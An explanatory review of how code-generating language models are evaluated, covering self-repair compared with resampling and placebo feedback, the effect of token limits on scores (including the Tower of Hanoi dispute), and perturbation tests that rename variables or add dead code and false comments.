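A coding agent can run its program and use the error message from a failed test to correct it. In self-repair, a model writes a program, software runs the tests, and if the program fails, the model receives it back with the error message and a request for a correction. This repeats until a program passes or the attempts run out. Extra attempts alone raise the pass rate, so the proper control is resampling, in which the model gets the same number of attempts at the original prompt but no information about its failures.

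### What attempts achieve on their own

If a model solves a problem 30% of the time and its attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A repair loop that reached 70% in four attempts would therefore have done worse than four independent attempts without error feedback.

Real models gain less because, like Qwen with the Popper skill, they solve some problems often and others never, so attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If a model solves half of the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half, its average is still 30%, but four attempts solve only about 49% of the problems. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.1% of HumanEval with its first answer and 79.9% with five samples. Five independent attempts with a 67.1% chance on every problem would have solved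 99.6%. An experimenter therefore has to run the resampling condition, because calculating its result from the average would set the standard too high.

An equal budget can mean equal attempts or equal tokens. A repair attempt has a longer prompt because it includes the failed program and the error message, and the model may write an explanation before the new program. Matching only the number of attempts therefore tends to favour repair. The stopping rule has to match too, because a method that stops at the first passing program uses fewer tokens than one that always writes all its answers.

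### Repairs counted against new programs

The matched comparison goes back to Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and CodeLlama-13b-instruct on HumanEval and on 300 problems from APPS, a harder benchmark that includes programming competition problems. Each model wrote several initial programs. For every failed one, it wrote one or more explanations of the error, each with a repaired program. Olausson and colleagues counted initial and repaired programs alike, so they compared ten initial programs with one repair each against 20 independent samples. Both methods used the same temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen.

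GPT-4's pass rate on APPS was 1.05 times that of resampling when it wrote ten initial programs and one repair for each. The ratio was 0.97 when it wrote two initial programs and ten repairs for each, 22 programs in all. Starting from more varied programs evidently helped more than repeatedly trying to fix the same ones.

The best settings gave relative gains in pass rate over resampling of up to 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and up to 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained little on APPS overall but up to 34% on the competition problems, where resampling solved so few that a small absolute gain could be a large relative one. Counting only programs leaves out the tokens used for explanations, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison counting all generated tokens and found the same overall trends.

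Code Llama and GPT-3.5 did better with a stronger model's explanations of their errors than with their own explanations or with resampling. But the stronger model could have written the program itself, so repair may not be the best use of it.

In another experiment, 16 people wrote a total of 80 explanations, two for each of 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. When it used the human explanations, 52.6% of the repairs passed, compared with 33.3% when it used its own. The failed programs and the number of repairs were the same, so the difference must come from the explanations. Of the 80 explanations from each source, 32 of GPT-4's and 7 of the human ones were obviously inaccurate. People also sometimes suggested a different algorithm, which gives the model part of a solution as well as information about its error.

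### Newer models, different sampling settings

Arimbur tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 with up to five attempts per problem. Repair raised their HumanEval scores by 4.9 to 17.1 percentage points over the first attempt. Arimbur also compared repair with five independent samples for four of the models.

| Model | Repair | Tokens | Resampling | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 195,000 | 79.9% | 219,000 |
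| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 112,000 | 90.9% | 231,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 155,000 | 86.0% | 255,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 102,000 | 92.7% | 223,000 |

When shown their errors, the three stronger models solved at least as many problems as they did with resampling, using 39% to 54% fewer tokens. Llama 3.1 8B used 11% fewer tokens but solved fewer problems.

The repair loop used fewer tokens than resampling, probably mostly because it stopped once a program passed, whereas the resampling total appears to include all five answers to every problem. If so, Llama 3.3 70B made 236 attempts in the repair loop, at about 475 tokens each, and 820 when resampling, at about 282 tokens each. If resampling had also stopped at the first success and needed a similar number of attempts, it would have used roughly 70,000 tokens, compared with 112,000 for repair.

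The pass rates have a different problem, which Arimbur acknowledges. The repair loop ran at temperature zero, while resampling ran at 0.8. Resampling needs some randomness to produce different programs, but randomness can make individual answers worse, so resampling may have solved fewer problems than it would have at a lower temperature. Running both methods at 0.8 would remove this confound.

The differences are also small. Repair solved four more problems than resampling for Llama 3.3 70B and six more for Scout. In another of Arimbur's experiments, Llama 3.3 70B's first-attempt score varied by five problems between runs with the same initial prompt, although the temperature was zero. Arimbur attributes this to the service that hosted the model.

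### Beating the baseline, then the placebo

Even if repair beat resampling in a fair comparison, that would not show that the model used the error message. A repair prompt also differs from the original prompt in length and layout, and it may tell the model to try something different. İşcan, who also ran the Popper-skill experiment, addressed this in *Form, Not Content?* (July 2026) with a two-gate rule. Real error content must first beat a baseline without the intervention, then a placebo with the same form but missing or mismatched error content. Passing only the first gate suggests that some other feature of the retry helped.

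İşcan tested Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 40 programming tasks for which all of the model's earlier samples had failed the public tests. The model wrote four programs per task in every condition, and a task counted as unlocked if at least one of them passed the public tests. In the prompt experiment, a controller that learned from earlier errors chose how to present the error information.

| Condition | Units unlocked |
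|---|---|
| Prompt with real errors | 10 |
| Prompt of the same form without error content | 12 |
| Prompt with errors from another unit | 8 |
| Prompt baseline | 7 |
| Adapter trained on real errors | 8 |
| Adapter trained on mismatched errors | 10 |
| No adapter | 8 |

To pass, the prompt with real errors had to unlock at least three more units than the baseline and five more than each placebo. It unlocked exactly three more than the baseline but two fewer than the content-free placebo. Even the lead over the baseline is weak evidence, because it rests on five units that only the real errors unlocked and two that only the baseline did (p = 0.23). The baseline was the same controller with learning during the run switched off, which may not be equivalent to plain resampling.

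In a pilot, the placebo lacked the task description as well as the error content, so almost any real prompt would have beaten it. İşcan restored the description before the main experiment.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. İşcan trained one adapter on 1,964 examples that combined a task, a failed program and its errors, and a placebo adapter on examples that paired the same errors with the wrong tasks. Both adapters fitted their training examples almost perfectly, yet the one trained on correctly matched errors had no advantage on the 40 test units. All three conditions also showed the model its failed program and real errors in later attempts, so the result tells us whether training on errors helps, but not whether showing them does.

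### Why 10 against 12 is not a tie

Two units were unlocked only with the real errors and four only with the content-free prompt. These counts give a rough 95% confidence interval of −17 to +7 percentage points for the effect of real error content. The unmodified model and the adapter trained on real errors each unlocked four units that the other did not, which gives an interval of about −14 to +14 percentage points. İşcan did not run an equivalence test, and these intervals are far too wide to show that real errors make no practical difference.

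The results are also uncertain because they rest on public tests alone. İşcan had reserved a set of hidden tests for a result that passed both gates, and none did. An earlier experiment shows that hidden tests can change a ranking. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), resampling produced programs that passed the public tests for 42 units, compared with 35 for repair with real errors, but each method had 26 after the hidden tests.

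*Form, Not Content?* also records a gain that İşcan withdrew. It came not from self-repair but from a method that used the results so far to choose among three sampling settings for the next program. The method appeared to raise the average best score (the share of public tests passed) by 6.0 points over the best fixed setting, but it had drawn 12 programs per unit, while the fixed settings had drawn only eight. With eight draws each, the gain fell to 2.2 points and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.20).

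In the original analysis, the adaptive method scored only 0.1 points higher than choosing settings at random with the larger budget. Most of the apparent gain therefore probably came from the four extra draws rather than the choice of settings.

### Which results pass both gates?

Four other experiments from 2026 compared real feedback with both a placebo and resampling.

In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 units that eight earlier programs had failed to solve. Every condition had four attempts. The placebo kept the failed program but replaced the facts about its errors with generic requirements.

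In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder models up to eight retries on the 378 Python problems in MBPP+. All retries used a temperature of 0.8, which avoids the confound in Arimbur's comparison. The placebo feedback consisted only of the failed program and a statement that it was incorrect.

In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) gave Qwen3.6-27B four attempts to write a proof for each of 167 difficult problems in Lean, a language whose software checks mathematical proofs. As a placebo, they paired the failed proof with an error message of similar type and length from another problem.

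In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm. The model had up to five retries after each of 252 initial failures. A lookup table turned the type of failure into short instructions, such as grasping the object before lifting it, and the prompt did not include the failed program. In the placebo condition, the instructions came from other episodes of the same task, with a different type of failure where possible.

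| Experiment | Real feedback | Placebo | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| İşcan, 0.5B to 1.5B models | 9.0% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Verma, 1.5B model | 68.8% | 68.8% | 74.9% |
| Verma, 7B model | 81.0% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Li and Li, 27B model | 24.0% | 16.2% | 26.9% |
| Aphale and Singh, 7B model | 85.3% | 86.1% | 68.3% |

None of these results shows error feedback beating both resampling and a placebo. In İşcan's experiment, 22 units were solved with real error facts but not with the placebo, and seven with the placebo but not with real facts. However, repair only matched resampling, and the advantage over the placebo reversed in a separate sample of 60 units. In the robot experiment, error feedback clearly beat resampling but not the placebo.

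Results for Verma's 1.5B model also show how much the measured benefit of repair depends on the control. Repair with real feedback appears to gain 12.2 points over the model's first attempts, which solved 56.6% of the problems, but it scores 6.1 points lower than resampling.

### The cost of showing the failed program

Real feedback can beat a placebo without beating resampling if seeing the failed program makes the model do worse. In İşcan's experiment, models that saw only their failed program and a request for a different solution unlocked eight units, compared with 26 for resampling. Adding facts about the errors raised the total to 26.

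Copying is a likely reason, because a model that largely repeats its previous program uses up its attempts without trying much that is new. Verma found that 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling.

Li and Li tested whether any failed proof would do the same harm. Qwen solved 18 problems when the prompt contained its own failed proof and 42 when it contained a failed proof of another theorem. Exact copies of its own failed proof made up 16.6% of answers with the first prompt and 0.6% with the second. A longer prompt containing Lean code therefore can't explain the loss.

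But leaving out the failed program does not always solve the problem. İşcan's models unlocked only 15 units when given only the error facts, still below the 26 for resampling. Li and Li's model solved 41 problems with the error message alone and 45 with a plain instruction to write a correct proof, a difference too small to show that the message hurt performance.

### Model size, task and quality of feedback

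A better model often starts from a better failed program. In Verma's experiments, showing the failed program without useful feedback lowered the score by 13.8 points for a DeepSeek-Coder model that initially solved 20.1% of the problems, but by only 1.9 points for the 7B Qwen model, which initially solved 70.9%. Across six configurations, the loss shrank as the initial score rose. That is too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with GPT-4's gains on APPS and Arimbur's better results for larger models.

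Model size alone does not reliably predict whether repair helps, since Li and Li found no advantage for repair with a 27B model. Their problems were difficult for that model, so its failed proofs may have been bad starting points. The model is the newest general-purpose one in these matched comparisons, and it ran with its reasoning mode off. The results may not carry over to the leading models of late 2026, which can reason at length about an error and run their own further tests.

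Specific error messages seem to help most. Fifty of the failed proofs in Li and Li's experiment used syntax from an older version of Lean. On these problems, adding the correct error message raised the number solved from 8 to 25. On the other 117, the number rose only from 10 to 15, a difference that could be due to chance. An error that identifies an obsolete command shows the model what to change, but a message that a proof step failed may leave the hard part of the proof unsolved.

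Arimbur's results suggest the same. The models eventually repaired about 77% of HumanEval programs that failed because of an undefined name, but only about 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong answer. However, Arimbur did not compare repair with resampling for each type of error, and new attempts may also fix undefined names more easily than faulty logic.

In the robot experiment, the useful part of the feedback was advice about the task. Aphale and Singh gave the model the same fixed instructions after every failure in a task, and it recovered from 86.1% of the failures, about as many as with matched feedback. The interval for the advantage of matched over mismatched feedback runs from −6.3 to +4.8 points, so identifying the right failure could still have a modest benefit.

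Such advice can also be given before the model fails. On 700 new scenes, a fixed guided prompt used from the first attempt led to success within six attempts in 92.4% of cases, compared with 89.6% for feedback after failures. The difference was not statistically significant, but the guided prompt used fewer tokens per success.

The advice can also be wrong for a task. One robot task required gripping a nut by its rim, but the advice was to grasp objects at the centre. Recovery was 82.5% with feedback, compared with 97.5% with resampling. A larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, recovered from 52 of 55 failures on a stacking task with either method, so feedback could have added at most three recoveries.

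### Which tokens count?

Counting attempts is a poor way to compare token use when each repair prompt includes the history of earlier failures. In a longer experiment by Li and Li, with 11 problems and up to 64 attempts, an average repair attempt had about 9,100 input tokens, compared with 115 for a new attempt. Qwen succeeded in 44.5% of runs when shown its failed proofs and their error messages, and in an estimated 62.8% with resampling. With so few problems, the interval for the difference (repair minus resampling) is wide, from −41.8 to +5.3 points.

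When Li and Li gave both methods 200,000 tokens, including input, repair trailed by 25.9 points, a gap that was statistically significant under one way of calculating the uncertainty but not under another. When they counted only generated tokens and allowed 20,000, the methods were level. Repair did not come out ahead under any of their ways of counting, but how far it trailed depended heavily on whether they included input tokens.

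## Has a failing model run out of skill or out of tokens?

A token limit can also make a model look less able than it is. Hard problems tend to need longer answers, so a model that solves the easy problems and fails the hard ones may lack the skill, or it may have reached the token limit before finishing its answers.

The output limit can cut an answer off in the middle, or the model can end its answer well before reaching the limit. In an agent that works through many steps, the context window can also fill up. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, counting the task, earlier commands and their results, and the model's new output.

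| What happened | What the record shows | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The limit cut the answer off | Output as long as the limit, no stop marker | A higher output limit |
| The model stopped early | A stop marker far below the limit, answer incomplete | A request for the rest, or for a shorter form of answer |
| The context window filled | Prompt and output together as long as the window | A larger window or a shorter history |

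A higher output limit helps only in the first case, and not with the shortened reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues observed after irrelevant text.

### When reasoning and answer share a limit

Reasoning models usually write their reasoning and their answer under a single output limit, so long reasoning can leave no room for the answer. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Coupling Tax*, split a model's accuracy into two parts:

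$$\text{accuracy} = F \times a_{\text{finished}} + (1 - F) \times a_{\text{cut off}}$$

Here $F$ is the share of answers that finish within the limit, and the two $a$ terms are the accuracies of finished and cut-off answers. With 512 tokens for each GSM8K problem, Qwen3-8B finished 37.4% of its answers and got 99.0% of those right. It got 31.8% of the cut-off answers right, because the grading software accepted a number from the unfinished reasoning. Its overall accuracy was 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8, or 56.9%.

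The same model scored 93.1% with its reasoning mode off. Reasoning therefore seems to lower the score by 36 points at this limit, but the gap had closed at 2,048 tokens. The short limit also made a larger model look worse. Qwen3.5-27B scored 95.5% with reasoning off but 18.4% with it on, because only 0.7% of its answers finished.

These are mathematics problems, where unfinished text may already contain the right number. In code generation, a token limit can lower scores even more, because an unfinished function usually fails every test.

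### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a public argument about whether token limits had caused a reported failure of reasoning. The researchers gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move.

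The models did well with few disks, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero at around eight or nine. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalise to more complex puzzles.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had measured output limits. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, and Lawsen counted about 10 tokens per move. The Claude and DeepSeek models could output at most 64,000 tokens.

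| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

No model could list the moves for 13 or more disks within the token limit, whatever its skill. Shojaee and colleagues later removed all cases above 12 disks. But the list for eight disks needs only 4% of the limit, and Lawsen acknowledges that the collapse came well before it. In an earlier version of the reply, Lawsen put the largest possible puzzle at six or seven disks, assuming that models write out the whole list again after every move. Readers pointed out that models don't do this.

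Lawsen's revised argument is that the models chose to stop early. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early probably explains some incomplete answers, but not the failures that Shojaee and colleagues describe, because their models made wrong moves. With 10 disks, the first error typically came within about 100 moves, or roughly 1,000 tokens into the list.

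Two reruns also found failures below the token limit. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position the model had reached. Every answer was short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude and DeepSeek models on up to eight disks with a 30,000-token limit. Performance still collapsed, although no answer reached the limit. When two of the models made each move through a tool that showed them the new position, they failed at even smaller sizes, often by going in loops. Su and colleagues ran each case only once, so the exact point of collapse is uncertain.

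The output limit therefore explains the failures with 13 or more disks but not those with eight to ten. The cause of the failures at eight is less clear, but occasional slips could produce a similar collapse even if skill at each move stayed the same. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would complete five disks in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8% and ten disks in 0.003%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that such mistakes in execution, rather than an inability to reason, cause models to fail when simple tasks are made longer.

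But a constant error rate cannot be the whole explanation, because it would put the first mistake at about the same move for every puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks and after more than 100 moves with 10. Sinha and colleagues also found that accuracy per step fell as tasks grew longer, partly because models make more mistakes when the context contains their earlier ones.

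*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system built from language models that completed a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake, so the collapse is not a fixed limit for such systems either.

### A program in place of a list

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They succeeded very often, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable rates. The models used fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas writing out the solution itself would have needed about 328,000.

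This shows that the models could write the program, which is what a code-generation benchmark would test, but not that they could carry out the procedure themselves. Shojaee and colleagues point out that standard solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, so the models may have recalled the program. When the researchers put the algorithm in the prompt and asked for the moves, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. Writing an algorithm and following it by hand for hundreds of steps are evidently different skills, so failure at one is weak evidence about the other.

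### Puzzles with no solution

The Apple experiment had another flaw, unrelated to tokens. Shojaee and colleagues included river-crossing puzzles that have no solution and counted every answer to them as a failure. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

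They have since limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, and note that their models mostly failed with three or more pairs, although three pairs can be solved in 11 moves. Those failures are real, but they did not extend to Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini had little trouble with a boat for two or for four, even with 100 pairs. It did worst with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Puzzle size is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and plotting accuracy against size can confuse the two.

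### Reasoning that leaves no room for code

The same problem arises with ordinary programming tasks. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of coding tasks, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response. It counted an overflow when a model reached the limit while still reasoning and so gave no answer.

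Overflow was rare on the short functions of EvalPlus, though OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of those tasks. It was much more common on the competition problems of LiveCodeBench and CodeContests, where several models overflowed on more than half the tasks in a set. Some models also overflowed often when they only had to predict the input of a short function, so long programs are not the only cause.

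Within the Qwen3 family, overflow fell sharply from the 8B model to the 32B model. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, the larger model finished less often, but it belonged to a newer generation, and their limit of 512 tokens cuts off ordinary reasoning. At 32,000 tokens, 94% of overflows contained a loop, in which the model kept repeating the same text. A higher limit would probably have let most of these models repeat themselves for longer.

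To test whether a model could have answered, Twist and colleagues ended its reasoning after a set number of tokens and let it write the program. This is a more direct test than rescoring the models with overflows left out, which they did not do. Ending the reasoning early raised CodeReason-7B's average pass rate by almost 20 percentage points, with the overall limit still at 32,000 tokens. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it is for the best of several cut-off points, chosen after seeing the results. Still, the model could evidently write many programs that were counted as failures in its ordinary score. OpenReason-7B did best with no reasoning.

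Reducing reasoning sometimes lowered scores. Qwen3-32B scored 25 points higher on LiveCodeBench and 30 points higher on CodeContests with reasoning on than with it off. Asking it to be brief lowered its average score by 17 to 19 points, although it seldom ran out of tokens.

*GVS5H* (2026) gives an example of separate scoring. A higher output limit raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on coding problems by 3.2 points to 70.0%. Its score was 71.8% when counting only the runs that produced code. GPT-5.6-Terra never reached its 128,000-token limit in 500 runs, so truncation explains none of its failures.

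### When an agent's window fills

A coding agent can fill its context window even if each of its answers is short, because every file it opens and every test it runs adds text to the history. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two settings of the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and decides which text it sees. One setting kept the full history and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened older tool results as the window filled, and also interrupted repeated failures and corrected some faulty commands.

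Qwen3.6-35B-A3B attempted the same 169 issues from SWE-bench Verified at each of three window sizes. The main score was the share of target tests fixed. A target test is one that failed before the repair and should pass after it.

| Window, tokens | Tests fixed, full history | Tests fixed, shortened history | Difference in points (95% interval) | Issues solved, full and shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
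| 20,480 | 28% | 49% | +21.1 (+14.1 to +28.3) | 43 and 72 |
| 43,008 | 54% | 60% | +6.4 (+0.5 to +12.4) | 76 and 87 |
| 262,144 | 69% | 69% | −0.3 (−4.5 to +3.9) | 102 and 101 |

When the model keeps the full history, it appears unable to solve most of these issues with the smallest window. With the largest window, it solves more than twice as many, and shortening the history no longer gives an advantage. The interval for the largest window includes differences of about four points in either direction, so the two settings may not be exactly equal.

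Lewis ran the three window sizes one after another, so other changes between runs may have contributed to the trend. It is also unclear which feature of the second setting helped. In the smallest window, that setting took about twice as many steps as the full-history setting, because full-history runs often ended when the window filled. Unlike the self-repair experiments, which matched the number of attempts, this comparison includes the benefit of the extra steps.

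Some gains did not come from the window. On FeatureBench, another set of coding tasks, the second setting with the largest window fixed 30.7% of the target tests, compared with 23.9% for the full history. Fewer than 1% of tasks filled that window. However, the two results came from different versions of the harness, and both settings solved only five tasks completely.

*NINJA* (2026) found a similar pattern for agents that search a repository for the code to change. With limits below 32,000 tokens, the agents often ran out and had to stop searching. Their accuracy levelled off once this became rare.

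### Rankings that reverse

A limit can also change which of two methods looks better. Dia (2026), in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, trained a model with a sampling method that discards unlikely tokens before each random choice and adjusts how many it discards. ("Truncation" in the title refers to discarding these tokens.) Dia compared this model with a baseline that discards none. The programming results are Elo ratings on Codeforces, a competition site, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning about 79% of contests.

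| Output limit | Difference from the baseline, Elo points |
|---|---|
| 8K tokens | −59 |
| 16K tokens | +230 |
| 32K tokens | +212 |

A test at 8K alone would have favoured the baseline. Dia suggests that the new method lost at 8K because it made correct, complete programs harder to reach in a small budget. It argues that answers being cut short does not explain the loss, because the method's solutions there had about 40% more tokens. But longer answers are also more likely to reach a limit, and an average length does not show how many did. The share of answers that hit the limit would help to decide between these explanations.

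Rankings of whole models can change with the token limit too. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models on mathematics and science questions with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Llama-3.3 70B led GPT-OSS 20B 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens, but GPT-OSS ranked first at 4,096 tokens with about 95%.

### Report a curve and the share cut off

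Evaluators can check whether a model is running out of tokens by measuring its score at several token limits and reporting the share of answers that reach each limit. In one test in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made no correct answers wrong. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one correct answer wrong. If the score is still rising with the limit and many answers reach it, the score partly measures the limit. Once the score is flat and almost no answers reach the limit, the remaining failures need another explanation.

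An experimenter can often measure accuracy at lower token limits from a single run by generating answers with a high limit, cutting them at shorter lengths and grading them again. This works if the model isn't told its limit, because it would have written the same text up to the cut. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026) used this method on 45,000 answers from three models. Halving the limit from 65,536 tokens would have removed only seven correct answers. Of the 31 answers that reached the full limit, 25 ended in exact repetition, so it is also worth checking cut-off answers for loops before attributing the failure to the limit.

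Leaving cut-off answers out of the score is a poor substitute for the curve, because models tend to finish the easier problems. In Guedes de Souza and Panisson's experiment, GPT-OSS 20B answered 51.0% of the 198 GPQA questions correctly at 4,096 tokens. It scored 85.9% on the 71 questions that all four models finished. Reporting both figures is reasonable, but the second applies only to those 71 questions.

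Each point on the curve also needs repeated runs. Guedes de Souza and Panisson found that 3% to 19% of questions went from right to wrong at a higher limit, even when they counted only finished answers. They attribute this to overthinking, but small variations in how the service ran the models are a more likely cause. The models always picked the most probable token, so raising the limit cannot change an answer that finished within the old one.

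A model that stops early will not show up in the share of cut-off answers, and its curve may also be flat. To find such cases, the experimenter has to count answers that end normally but are incomplete, such as a program with a placeholder where a function should be.

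## Do models follow what a program does or what its names and comments suggest?

A model can finish its answer without reaching its token limit and still get it wrong because it relied on a function's name instead of its code. A longer prompt or a higher output limit won't reveal this, since the name stays the same in every condition. Experimenters instead use perturbation tests, in which they edit a program or its description and compare the model's results before and after.

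### One function in four versions

This Python function counts the words that are longer than a limit:

```python
def count_long(words, limit):
    total = 0
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

For the words "tree", "oak" and "willow" and a limit of 3, it returns 2. Renaming the function and its variables does not change that:

```python
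def f(a, b):
    c = 0
    for d in a:
        if len(d) > b:
            c += 1
    return c
```

Nor does dead code, which never runs:

```python
def count_long(words, limit):
    total = 0
    if False:
        total = len(words)
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

A false comment has no effect on the result either:

```python
def count_long(words, limit):
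    # Return the length of the longest word.
    total = 0
    for word in words:
        if len(word) > limit:
            total += 1
    return total
```

Renaming removes a cue, because the name no longer suggests that the function counts something. The other two edits add cues that point to particular wrong answers, so the error shows what misled the model. A model that treats the dead lines as live code starts the count at 3 and answers 5, and one that follows the comment answers 6.

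To check that an edit preserves behaviour, experimenters run the original and edited programs on the same inputs and compare the results. New comments need no check, because Python ignores them. A few tests can miss a mistake, such as an accidental change from `>` to `>=`, because a test with only "tree" and "willow" would still return 2. Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *A Jagged Frontier*, therefore tried each of their 14 edits on three Python projects with 10,060 to 19,917 tests each, and no test changed its outcome. For renaming, Shen and colleagues also compared the structure of the two programs, which should be identical apart from the names. They excluded names that a program looks up while it runs, because renaming those can change its behaviour.

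Edits to an English description can't be checked by running it, so human judges must check whether the meaning has changed. *ReCode* (2022), an early benchmark of this kind, applied more than 30 types of edit to the docstrings, function names, syntax and formatting of HumanEval and MBPP problems. Judges confirmed that over 90% of the edited prompts kept their meaning. For the rest, the correct program may have changed.

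### Predicting what a program returns

In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, a Python program and an input and asked for the output. This tests how well models read code rather than write it. Of the 1,279 questions, 800 came from CRUXEval, a set of short synthetic programs, and 479 from LiveCodeBench, which has human-written programs. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the models answered without reasoning first.

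| Edit | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder names | −2.4 | −8.2 | −4.6 |
| Conditions in a roundabout form | −1.5 | −1.9 | −1.6 |
| Dead code | −8.0 | −3.9 | −6.5 |
| Names, conditions and dead code together | −13.2 | −15.5 | −14.0 |
| False comments | −12.0 | −16.0 | −13.5 |
| False messages in print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 | −13.3 |
| A plausible but wrong hint | −7.1 | −17.8 | −11.1 |

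Renaming lowered scores much more on LiveCodeBench than on CRUXEval, probably because every CRUXEval function is already named `f`. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 1.7 points on CRUXEval and 16.8 on LiveCodeBench.

Telling DeepSeek-V3 to ignore false comments helped much more when it reasoned step by step. On LiveCodeBench, the comments lowered its accuracy from 67.8% to 39.7% when it answered directly, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. With step-by-step reasoning, the comments lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 70.2%, and the instruction raised it to 82.1%. The experiment had no neutral comments of the same length, so some of the loss may come from the extra text rather than its false content. Across all models, Lam and colleagues report an average loss of 23.2% of the original accuracy for direct answers and 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning.

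In a reversed task, the models saw a program's output and had to find an input that produces it. False comments slightly raised the average score on this task. Several inputs can be correct, and the comments sometimes led a model to skip part of the program and still find a valid input. A stable or rising score therefore doesn't prove that a model ignored the comments.

Wrong hints could also mislead models trained to reason at length. On LiveCodeBench, they lowered o3-mini's accuracy at high effort from 100% to 71.6%, and its average reasoning grew from 1,084 tokens to 3,767. Some answers reached the 20,000-token limit, but that cannot explain the whole loss, because 28% of the answers were wrong and, given that average, at most 19% could have been that long. DeepSeek-R1 lost only 0.6 points on the same questions.

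Later the same year, *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kinds of edit to a new set of programs. GPT-5 answered 99.5% of the unedited questions correctly and lost no accuracy on average when the programs were edited, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 1.0%. False comments still reduced o4-mini's accuracy by 13.6% and Qwen3-235B's by 27.6%. Most models that answered without reasoning did worse. GPT-4.1 lost 22.9% on average, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 6.7%. The best reasoning models of 2025 could evidently follow the code in short programs despite such edits.

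### Separating dead code from added length

Dead code makes a program both longer and more confusing. Lam and colleagues inserted branches that never run, functions that nothing calls, and global variables that share names with local ones. They compared the edited programs only with the originals, so the 6.5-point loss may come from the confusion or from the added length.

An inert insertion of equal length can separate the effect of misleading content from the effect of added length. In `count_long`, the dead line `total = len(words)` under `if False:` interferes with the count if a model treats it as live code. An experimenter could replace that line with `colour = max(shades)` and adjust the names until the token counts match. The program would then be just as long and still contain a dead branch, but the branch would have nothing to do with the count. As with a length-matched distractor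 in a prompt, the difference in accuracy between the misleading and inert versions is the content effect.

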